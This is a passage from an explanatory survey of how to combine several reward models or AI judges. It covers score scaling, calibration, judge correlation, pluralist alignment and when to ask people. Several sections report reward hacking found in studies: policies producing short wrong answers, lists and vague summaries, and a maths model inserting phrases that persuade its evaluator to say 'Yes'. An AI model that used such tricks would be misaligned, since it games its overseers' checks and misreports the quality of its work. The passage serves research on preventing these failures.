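### Putting scores on a common scale

Zou and colleagues adjust both the zero point and the scale when they combine several reward models. For each prompt, they take each model's scores for the candidate responses, subtract their average, and divide by their standard deviation. With this adjustment to the four actions in the running example, averaging still selects A and minimax regret still selects B, but the worst-case rule selects B instead of C.

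Standardising assumes that the stakes are the same under every model and in every prompt. This is a useful correction if V3's scores range widely because its units are small, but if they range widely because V3 rates a response as disastrous, standardising removes the information that cautious rules need. It also magnifies trivial differences. Scores of 5.00, 5.01 and 5.02 become −1, 0 and 1, just as scores of 0, 5 and 10 do.

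A more demanding remedy is to calibrate every model against the same target. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend doing this for reward models and AI judges on examples reserved for this purpose. If 70% of the answers that one judge scores at 3 are correct, and so are 70% of those that another scores at 8, both scores become 0.7. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding the ranks, because the difference between first and second place may be much larger for one judge than for another.

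A judge that is calibrated across a whole dataset can still score responses to a particular prompt too high. Suppose two judges both give response X a 5, but the first gives response Y a 6.5 and the second gives it a 3.5. Each response averages 5, but the minimum and the variance penalty both favour X because the judges agree on it. If the second judge adds 3 to every score for this prompt, X gets 5 and 8 while Y gets 6.5 from both judges. The averages still tie, but the minimum and the variance penalty now favour Y.

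Calibration also needs a measurable target. Designers can check whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, but V1 and V3 differ on whether people would welcome A. If designers could measure that directly, they would no longer need to combine the two models. They can calibrate only on familiar cases and hope that the units still match in the disputed ones.

### When the combining rule creates something to exploit

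Even if all the scores share a scale, a model may learn to exploit the rule that combines them. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct result, the required format and a suitable length. A short, correctly formatted but wrong answer earns 2 of the 3 points. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Once short wrong answers dominated the samples, there were few correct answers for training to reinforce.

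This training reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three maths tests from 55.9% to 37.5%. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards raised the average only to 45.9%. At those weights, a correct answer that fails on format and length gets the same total reward as a wrong answer that succeeds on both.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy adjusts the weights during training, raising them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. Accuracy reached 60.7%, but the average scores for format and length fell from about 94% to about 70%. The plain average of the three was therefore 66.8%, lower than the 75.4% with fixed weights. The fixed weights produced a bad result only if accuracy matters most, a view that most people would share but that equal weights don't reflect.

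*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to favor the easier of two rewards. Suppose one strategy gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, while another always gives a short answer but a correct one only 10% of the time. If each success earns half a point, the first strategy averages 0.505 and the second 0.55. Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of training, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone ends up with the second strategy. This happens whenever the secondary reward, here brevity, is easier to get, even if training starts with a strong preference for correct answers.

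They tested this with two secondary rewards. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want. The other rewarded negative final answers, an artificial flaw that conflicts with correctness on about 95% of the problems. The table gives the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | With brevity reward | With negative-answer reward |
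|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Sum after standardising each reward | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Secondary reward only for correct answers | 0.581 | 0.632 |

Standardising the rewards did not help, which suggests that comparable units are not enough to control their influence on training. No weight was reliably safe either. The 90% weighting worked with the negative-answer reward here, but the same weighting left a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solving only 4% of the problems.

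Li and colleagues' theorem does not cover the minimum, because the minimum gives no credit for the secondary reward alone. The minimum still failed, partly by its own standard. With the brevity reward, training on it produced nine-token guesses that were both short and correct 20.5% of the time, while the last method in the table achieved this 33.2% of the time. Training had therefore settled on a poor strategy when a better one was available.

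That last method scores a wrong answer 0, a correct answer 0.5, and a correct answer that also has the secondary quality 1. To decide which reward should come first, Li and colleagues briefly train a model on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This method picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change in behaviour doesn't prove that a reward matches what people want.

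These remedies don't transfer easily to V1, V2 and V3. The weights on accuracy, format and length express how much each quality matters, while the weights on V1, V2 and V3 express how likely each guess is to be right. Requiring a passing score under V1 before giving any other reward would mean assuming that V1 is correct. Raising V3's weight because the system scores badly under it would mean treating V3 as more likely to be right without new evidence for it.

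The warning about easy rewards applies here too. If training can raise one reward model's score by 50 points but the others' by only 5, an average of the scores will mostly reflect that model, however improbable the large gain is. Taking the minimum score would limit this effect but give the most influence to the model whose score is hardest to raise.

### When the candidates are different people

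The same table of scores can also describe a disagreement. Suppose V1, V2 and V3 are the correct value models for 60%, 30% and 10% of people, and the system must choose one action for everyone. Choosing A would then be certain to give a tenth of the population a score of −20. The worst-case rule still picks C, but the reason for using it is now to protect the worst-off group, not to guard against error.

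The earlier arguments for caution can't justify this choice, because they concern what the system might have got wrong. A group that makes up 4.4% of the population still matters, even though designers might reasonably drop a hypothesis once its probability falls to 4.4%. More feedback might show that V3 is false as a hypothesis about one person, but if V3 describes a real minority, more feedback will only make that description more accurate.

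The worst-case rule therefore needs a moral defence here. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) appeal to the egalitarian principle that society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. The main rival is Harsanyi's theorem, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify adding up people's utilities. On that view, A's benefits to 90% of people can outweigh its harm to the rest. Defenders of the worst-off can reply that benefits to some people don't compensate others for a serious loss, and data about preferences wouldn't settle this dispute.

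Comparisons may not show whether people have different value models or share one and sometimes make mistakes. If 90% of choices favour A over C, everyone might share one value model and make a mistake a tenth of the time, or a tenth of people might consistently prefer C. Asking the same people again would help to distinguish these cases. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method that needs no information about who made each choice. It learns a set of reward functions in which the share that prefers a response matches the share of annotators who chose it. This preserves minority views, but without further information it could also preserve careless answers as if they were minority views.

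Chakraborty and colleagues showed how ordinary training can fail a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained a single reward model on everyone's comparisons. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

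Their method starts with two reward models. It assigns each user to the model that better predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps. It then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, at each step improving the reward of whichever group is worse off. On one dataset, the two groups preferred the resulting model to the starting model 57.5% and 60.0% of the time. With a single reward model trained on data with the ten-to-one imbalance, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

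The fairer comparison is probably with a single reward model that learned from equal numbers of each group, since Chakraborty and colleagues' method did too. That model scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The test had only 50 prompts, so a standard error could be about 7 points, which makes the advantage less certain than it looks. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. A review can be both, so that experiment doesn't show how much a majority would have to give up when preferences conflict.

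Comparing people's scores raises the problem of scale again. The group with the lowest reward might be in the worst position, or its reward model might just have a low zero point or a large scale. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem by using only each person's ranking of policies. They describe policies by their action frequencies, as BROIL does, and measure the share of all possible policies that a person likes no better than the chosen one. Multiplying someone's rewards by 10 or adding 100 to them doesn't change this share.

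Some policy provably gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. Suppose three people each object to a different one of three actions. Taking each action a third of the time gives each person a share of 4/9, or about 44%. No policy can give all three a larger share, because every policy takes at least one of the actions at least a third of the time.

Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who could visit only one warehouse at a time and five people who each cared about a different warehouse. Each person's penalty for an incident had a random scale. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. It was 0.44 for the policy that maximised the sum of rewards, 0.29 for the one that maximised the lowest reward, and 0.02 for the one that gave everyone the highest possible share. Maximising the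 lowest reward is meant to protect the worst-off person, but even this rule was unfair when the scales were arbitrary.

Alamdari and colleagues rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring inequality, so this test favours methods that ignore scale. If one person's penalties are larger because incidents actually hurt them more, the rescaled results count their serious loss the same as someone else's minor inconvenience.

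## Whether the candidates make different mistakes

Putting the scores on a common scale does not protect against a shared error, which is a mistake that all the candidates make. In the running example, the cautious rules avoid A only because V3 scores it at −20. If V3 had also failed to penalize the harm and had scored A at 9, A's scores would be 10, 8 and 9, and averaging, the worst-case rule, CVaR, the variance penalty and minimax regret would all pick it. The variance penalty would even be smaller for A than for B, because the three models' scores for A are closer together.

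An ensemble can still correct mistakes that only some of its members make. Suppose a response has a true value of 0, and some of five reward models score it 10 while the rest score it correctly. The table shows the combined score, with λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty.

| Models that overrate the response | Average | Median | Variance penalty | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
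| 3 | 6 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The minimum of the five scores stays at 0 as long as one model scores the bad response correctly, but no aggregation rule helps once all five are wrong. If each model independently had an even chance of overrating a bad response, all five would overrate it about 3% of the time. If they always made the same mistake, all five would overrate it half the time, and the ensemble would be no safer than a single model. Optimisation increases the risk because it searches for responses that every model overrates.

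### Disagreement as a warning

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong. Their reward models learned from people's comparisons of summaries. Each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer. To add variety, they dropped a random half of the comparisons for each member and counted the rest twice.

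A single human choice doesn't show how often people would choose the same way, so it is a poor measure of a model's error. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained the ensembles on choices sampled from that model. This let them compare each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and no higher than 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

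The ensembles also did little to help choose which comparisons to show people. In one test, the system repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and requested a human judgement on the one where its members' predictions differed most. After 4,096 judgements, it was no more accurate than a system that had picked comparisons at random. A similar method had worked in simulated robotics and Atari games.

The reward model's probabilities were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred that summary roughly 70% of the time. Evidently, a model's probabilities can be well calibrated on average without identifying which of its predictions are wrong.

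Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the amount of feedback needed, but only because the reward models stay close to that starting point, and so to each other. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of a single large one. Their evidence came only from summaries, and they thought that ensembles with thousands of members might do better.

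### Five reward models and noisy labels

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested the combining rules by repeating Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiment with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters each. They also made a second version of the training data with 25% of the labels flipped, because human labellers disagree at about that rate.

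In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually fell under averaging, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. A single member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average.

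These percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, but win rates do not. With noisy labels, the response chosen by averaging had a higher gold score than a single model's choice 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. By this measure, most of the gain in best-of-n came from using five models and very little from combining them cautiously.

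Caution mattered more in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels and reward models of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the average beat those trained on a single model only 50.8% of the time. The minimum raised this to 57.9% and the variance penalty to 59.0%. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times larger, 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

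Disagreement between the reward models was a useful signal in this experiment. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the average of reward models that had learned from noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5 times. With the variance penalty, it grew only about 20%. Training on the average therefore moved the policy towards responses that some models scored much higher than others did, and a cautious rule can help with such responses.

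Of the five reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons did not suffer from overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did. Ordinary testing would therefore not have identified the best model in advance, which is a reason to keep several models even if one looks best.

The sample answers suggest that the ensembles could not fix factual errors. Coste and colleagues asked each trained policy for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model repeated the same sentences about a "major hub" until it ran out of space. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty were much less repetitive, but one put Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre. Reward models this small probably all lacked the information needed to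 detect a false distance, so their disagreement would have given no warning.

### Exploits that every member rewarded

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

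The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the policy before optimisation. The results are for the largest reward models, using best-of-64 for summaries and best-of-32 for dialogue.

| Reward models | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
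| Five pretraining seeds, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning. The minimum did worse than the average except for summaries when the reward models were small and came from different pretraining runs, where it did slightly better.

Another measurement shows how much error came from shared pretraining. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks at 2.88 on average. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored them at 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored them at 2.35. If 2.35 is closest to the truth, models with the same pretraining shared about half of the overestimate, and an ensemble of them could not have detected that half.

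Reinforcement learning still caused overoptimisation with the smallest reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on the summary task, the evaluator's score fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model. With the average of five differently pretrained models, the score fell less, from −0.34 to −0.82.

They also looked directly at what the policies had learned to write, using the average of differently pretrained reward models:

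- About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, whether people had preferred the answer or rejected it. After training, the figure was about 50%.
- Summaries of online posts became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with more copying, and training greatly exaggerated that preference.
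- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles can't prevent these exploits because every member rewards them. Their evidence is stronger for vague news summaries than for lists. Every member made the summaries vaguer, but only three of the five individually led to lists in about half of answers. Taking the minimum of the members' scores might therefore have limited lists better than averaging them did.

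Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well near the line between good and bad responses in the training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members may extend a pattern in the same wrong way.

### Why the two studies differ

Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on labels from a gold model, with some labels flipped at random. Random flips have no consistent pattern, so models with different seeds can fit them in different ways, and combining the models removes part of the resulting error. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used human comparisons, which contain real regularities, such as a slight preference for length, that every model can learn and exaggerate.

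The two experiments also measured success differently. In the experiment with synthetic labels, the gold model defines what is good, so a habit that it scores highly doesn't count as an exploit, even if it looks silly to a person. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs directly and added a second evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on the human comparisons. Its ratings showed more overoptimisation than those of the evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

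The strength of optimisation may explain the weak results for the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at best-of-64, where results with single models were still improving. Overoptimisation had not yet set in, so the minimum had little harm to prevent and its excessive caution mostly made results worse. Coste and colleagues selected from up to nearly 200 times as many responses. In reinforcement learning, however, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each setting of the KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues measured policies during training, when a policy may not yet have found every exploit.

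A later paper, *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), gave one reward model three final layers, each of which produced its own score, and used the lowest. Policies trained on this score reached about the same gold reward as those trained on three separate reward models, with much less computation. The separate models all started from the same language model, so the result shows only that fine-tuning them separately added little. This fits the finding that differences in pretraining matter more, but it doesn't show how either ensemble would have compared with one of differently pretrained models.

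### Evaluators from different developers

Language models from different companies should be more varied than models that differ only in their random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried an ensemble of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Their method trains a model to solve maths problems without showing it the right answers. An evaluator reads each solution and answers the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes". When a 4-billion-parameter model evaluated its own solutions, its accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from about 30% to more than 90%.

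When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made a "yes" from the evaluator more likely.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The model had found incorrect solution templates that most of the evaluators endorsed.

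This is a fairly demanding test because an average of logarithms is more cautious than an ordinary average. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. Rentschler and Roberts did not test a strict minimum, which would have been more cautious still and might have prevented the collapse if at least one evaluator had consistently rejected the templates.

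### What calibration leaves out

Most work on reward-model uncertainty uses one method without checking it against others. *RewardUQ* compares four. The first trains 20 small scoring networks on top of a fixed language model. The second trains eight sets of small adjustments to the language model's weights. The third switches off random parts of one model and measures how much its scores change. The fourth computes an approximate posterior for the final layer.

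Each method gives an interval for the reward of each response, and these intervals imply upper and lower bounds on how often people should prefer one response to another. If the lower bounds for a group of comparisons average 60% but people chose the first response only 55% of the time, the bound has failed by 5 percentage points. The average failure was usually below 4 points. A method can pass this test by making its intervals very wide, so *RewardUQ* also ranks methods by how often they make confident, correct predictions, with a deduction for confident, wrong ones.

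No method was best throughout. The starting model and its size mattered most, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to greater overconfidence. The bounds from the 20 small networks became much less reliable at 32 billion parameters when the networks started from a general-purpose language model.

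*RewardUQ* tested these methods on a fixed benchmark, not in reinforcement learning. A reward model can be well calibrated on a benchmark and still make mistakes that optimisation exploits. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 comparisons and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated whether the 100 mistakes are scattered at random or all involve the same trick, but a policy can exploit a single trick much more easily than scattered mistakes.

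### How many judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab work out how much protection correlated judges provide, where a judge is a reward model or a language model that grades responses. Suppose there are J judges, the error of each has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of their average error is then

(1/J²) × [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

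The first term in the brackets on the left adds up the judges' own variances, and the second adds up the covariances between every pair. If the judges were independent, N of them would have an average error with variance σ²/N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges:

N = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones.

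| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding judges soon helps little, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is their correlation. Lowering the correlation between five judges from 0.5 to 0.25 helps more than adding any number of judges while the correlation stays at 0.5.

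Under the same assumptions, if the judges have no separate offsets for each prompt, the average variance between their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This and the variance of the average error add up to σ². For five judges with a correlation of 0.9, the variance between scores is 0.08σ² and the variance of the average error is 0.92σ². For five independent judges, the figures are 0.8σ² and 0.2σ². Among panels whose members are equally accurate, the one that disagrees least therefore has the least accurate average, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the wrong panel.

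In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges from three model families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With best-of-32 sampling and one of the two language models, going from one judge to four reduced the panel's overrating of its chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80. But the chosen response's shortfall from the best of the 32 fell only from 1.80 to 1.62, so less inflated scores, though useful, don't necessarily lead to much better choices.

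They also compared rules for combining five judges' scores on 120 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each problem by a small language model. At least one attempt was correct on 44 of the problems. Averaging the scores selected a correct attempt on 12 of these, while taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement each did so on 13. The single judge that had looked best beforehand selected a correct attempt on 9. A difference of one problem is no evidence that the cautious rules work better than averaging, but the test was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Every rule failed on most of the 44 problems, which suggests that the judges' shared weaknesses mattered much more than the choice of rule.

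### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges score a response at 8, 7 and 9. Its true quality might be 8, with errors of 0, −1 and 1, or it might be 2, with errors of 6, 5 and 7. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases.

Afrin and Shihab prove this. They write each judge's score as the true quality q plus an error. They then add to q any function h of the responses that averages zero, and subtract h from every judge's error. Every score stays the same, but the shared part of the error changes by h. Since h could be large for exactly the responses that a policy learns to produce, no calculation that uses only the judges' scores can measure the shared error. The averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement in the earlier sections all use only the judges' scores.

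The result assumes nothing about how the judges work. Someone who knows more about the structure of their errors, or a method that uses other information, may be able to do better. For example, Yu and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar responses uses the reward model's internal activity as well as its score. The proof leaves open whether such a signal can catch a shared error, but the signal would do so only if the mistakes occur mostly in unfamiliar responses.

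### How much a search can exploit

Best-of-n tends to select overrated responses. Afrin and Shihab bound how far a panel's average score can overrate the response it selects. Let zᵢ be the judges' average error on response i. They assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v, a condition called sub-Gaussian. For any positive number t,

e^(t × E[largest z]) ≤ E[e^(t × largest z)] ≤ sum of E[e^(t × zᵢ)] ≤ n × e^(t²v/2)

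The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, and the second because the largest term can't exceed the sum of all the terms. The third is the assumption about rare errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[largest z] ≤ (ln n)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln n / v), where it equals √(2v ln n). On average, the panel overrates its chosen response by at most this much, apart from any offset that applies to the whole prompt. Because the chosen response scores at least as high as the truly best one, its true quality can fall short only by the difference between their errors, which is at most twice the bound on average.

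The table shows the bound on overrating when each judge's error has a variance of 1 and is normally distributed.

| Panel | n = 16 | n = 1,000 | n = 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.35 | 3.72 | 4.34 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| Five independent judges | 1.05 | 1.66 | 1.94 |

The bound for five independent judges with 12,500 responses is lower than the bound for a single judge with 16 responses. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lose most of that advantage.

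The bound grows slowly with n because the assumption excludes rare but very large errors, which are the most dangerous ones. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes every judge overrate it by 20. This adds only 0.04 to the variance of the errors, and a test on a few hundred responses would probably not include the phrase. But v would have to be at least 22 for the bound to cover this error. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that measuring the variance and correlation of errors doesn't show that the assumption holds.

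The proof also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors on new responses still satisfy the same assumptions given what the search has learned. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition because it makes overrated responses more common.

### Checking against outside measures

Measuring a shared error requires evidence of quality from outside the panel. A common standard is a stronger judge, but that judge makes mistakes too. If the judge underrates a response by 1, every panel member appears to overrate it by 1, so the judge's error looks exactly like an error the panel shares.

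Suppose five judges make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the standard's own errors have a variance of 0.5. The panel's average error has a variance of 0.2, but it appears to be 0.7 when measured against the standard. The judges' errors also appear to have a correlation of one third, so the panel seems equivalent to 2.1 independent judges instead of 5. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5, but they compared them with a single held-out judge, so their estimate may be too low for this reason.

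Their correction uses two outside measures. Let z be the panel's average error, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two measures. The panel's apparent errors are z − η₁ and z − η₂. If the three errors are independent, the noise cancels in the covariance between the two apparent errors:

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z)

In the example, this recovers the true value of 0.2. The correction worked well in simulations where the errors really were independent.

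Independence is much harder to ensure with real judges. If the panel and both outside measures all overrate confident writing, that shared mistake cancels along with the noise, and the panel looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. They tried two held-out judges from different model families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge must be a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, where people most need a learned judge.

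Precise measurement also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab devised a certificate that bounds the loss from a search when the scores have a fixed range, without assuming errors are normally distributed. With 80 pairs of responses, the bound was no tighter than the one the score range already implies. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

A small amount of outside evidence can still change what a policy learns, even if it is too little to measure the error precisely. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer into the evaluator's instructions for a fraction of the maths problems. When they did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout training. When they did it for 1%, accuracy declined only slightly, whereas none of the four evaluators without true answers had prevented the collapse.

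The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose a persuasive template raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on unchecked problems, which adds about 0.04 to the reward. On a checked problem, a wrong answer might lower that probability to 0.001, which subtracts about 6.9. Even if only 1% of problems are checked, the average loss is about 0.07, which is more than the gain. This method, like calibration against a common target, works only where designers can check the answers.

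### Which kinds of diversity help

Fine-tuning the candidates with different random seeds is the easiest way to make them differ, and it reduced overoptimisation in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Giving each candidate a different random sample of the comparisons seems to add little. Gleave and Irving found slightly better uncertainty estimates with resampling, but the difference was not statistically significant.

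In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create variety inside a single reward model. They make eight copies of some of its layers, train seven to specialise in different inputs and the eighth to handle all inputs, and then merge the copies by taking a weighted average of their parameters. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions of this method generally reached higher gold rewards than ensembles of four reward models combined by the average, the minimum or a variance penalty, although the gold reward still declined after its peak.

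The members of each ensemble in that test differed only in their seeds, so it is unclear whether the method would beat an ensemble of differently pretrained models. The gold model had also learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could share any mistakes they learned from them. Blending the copies also leaves no separate scores whose disagreement could serve as a warning.

Separate pretraining has the best support among the methods that vary only how the models are trained, but it is expensive. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others could study such ensembles without pretraining their own. Using models from different developers is an easier way to get different pretraining, although developers may use similar text and feedback. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two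 independent votes, and another study that found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 language models.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. Suppose five judges have errors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and designers replace them with five judges whose errors have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.2. The effective number of judges rises from 1.7 to 2.8, but the variance of the average error also rises, from 0.6 to 0.72. Coste and colleagues trained every reward model on all the comparisons because each model makes more mistakes when it learns from less data.

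## Whether to hedge or to ask people

Hedging limits the damage from a wrong value model, but it leaves the system as uncertain as before. In the running example, a system that knew the correct value model would choose A under V1 or V2 and C under V3, for an average score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.5. Always choosing C averages 1.9, so hedging this way loses an average of 6.6 per decision, and this loss does not shrink over time. If people could identify the correct model for a one-time deduction of 50 from the total score, asking them would give a higher expected total than hedging with C after eight decisions.

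### What an answer is worth

Suppose the system can give up some of its score to learn for certain which value model is correct. It would give up at most the amount by which it expects to gain from knowing, as measured by its own rule for combining the models.

| Rule | Without the answer | With the answer | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 6.4 (A) | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 2.75 (B) | 6.25 | 3.5 |
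| CVaR, worst 20% | 1.5 (C) | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Worst-case rule | 1 (C) | 1 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | regret of 5 (B) | regret of 0 | 5 |

Under minimax regret, the system would pay up to 5 for the answer, because the answer removes all regret except the price. If it could choose at random instead of asking, it would pay up to 4. The answer is also worth more under moderate caution than under averaging, because a system that knows V3 is wrong can choose A without the risk.

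Under the worst-case rule, the answer has no value because C is already the best action under V3. Learning that V3 is correct would change nothing, and learning that V1 or V2 is correct would improve only scores that the rule ignores. If asking reduced the score by 0.1, it would still raise the average from 1.9 to 8.4, but the system would not ask because its guaranteed score would fall from 1 to 0.9. If asking did not reduce the score, the rule would rate asking and not asking equally, and designers could break the tie in favour of asking.

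A variance penalty can make the system prefer not to have an answer, rather than merely be indifferent to it. With the answer, the system scores 10, 8 or 1. These scores are never lower than C's 2, 2 and 1, but they vary much more. If λ is above about 0.95, the system would turn down the answer even if getting it took no resources.

A worst-case system does gain from learning when different value models favour different actions and every compromise is costly. The value of a perfect answer is

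min over v of (best score under v) − max over a of (lowest score of a)

where v is a value model and a is an action. If people want either 100 paperclips or 100 staples, making 50 of each guarantees 50, while knowing which they want guarantees 100. The system would therefore give up as many as 50 objects for the answer.

The statistician Leonard Savage rejected the worst-case rule because following it can mean acting as if one knew nothing, however much relevant evidence one could gather. He made this objection in a 1951 article, quoted in slides from cemmap, a research centre in London, and believed that minimax regret escapes it. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) quotes his verdict that the worst-case rule is "utterly untenable for statistics".

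Parmigiani replied that minimax regret can have the same fault. In the running example, asking only whether V1 is correct would be worth 0.7 to an averaging system but nothing to a system that minimises regret without randomising, because B would still have a regret of 5 if V3 were correct. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, defends Savage's distinction. In some problems no experiment has any value under the worst-case rule, but one can always devise an experiment that has value under minimax regret. Sadler adds that averaging also gives some relevant experiments no value.

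### Paying for evidence and then ignoring it

A worst-case system may also give up points to get evidence and then not use it. In Taylor's toy case, following the signal has an expected score of 3.75 and the compromise guarantees 3, so the system would give up as much as 0.75 points for the signal. But once the signal arrives, both value models are still possible, and the outcome it points to could score 0. A system that reapplies the worst-case rule at that point therefore chooses the compromise. Taylor's design avoids this by choosing the whole policy in advance.

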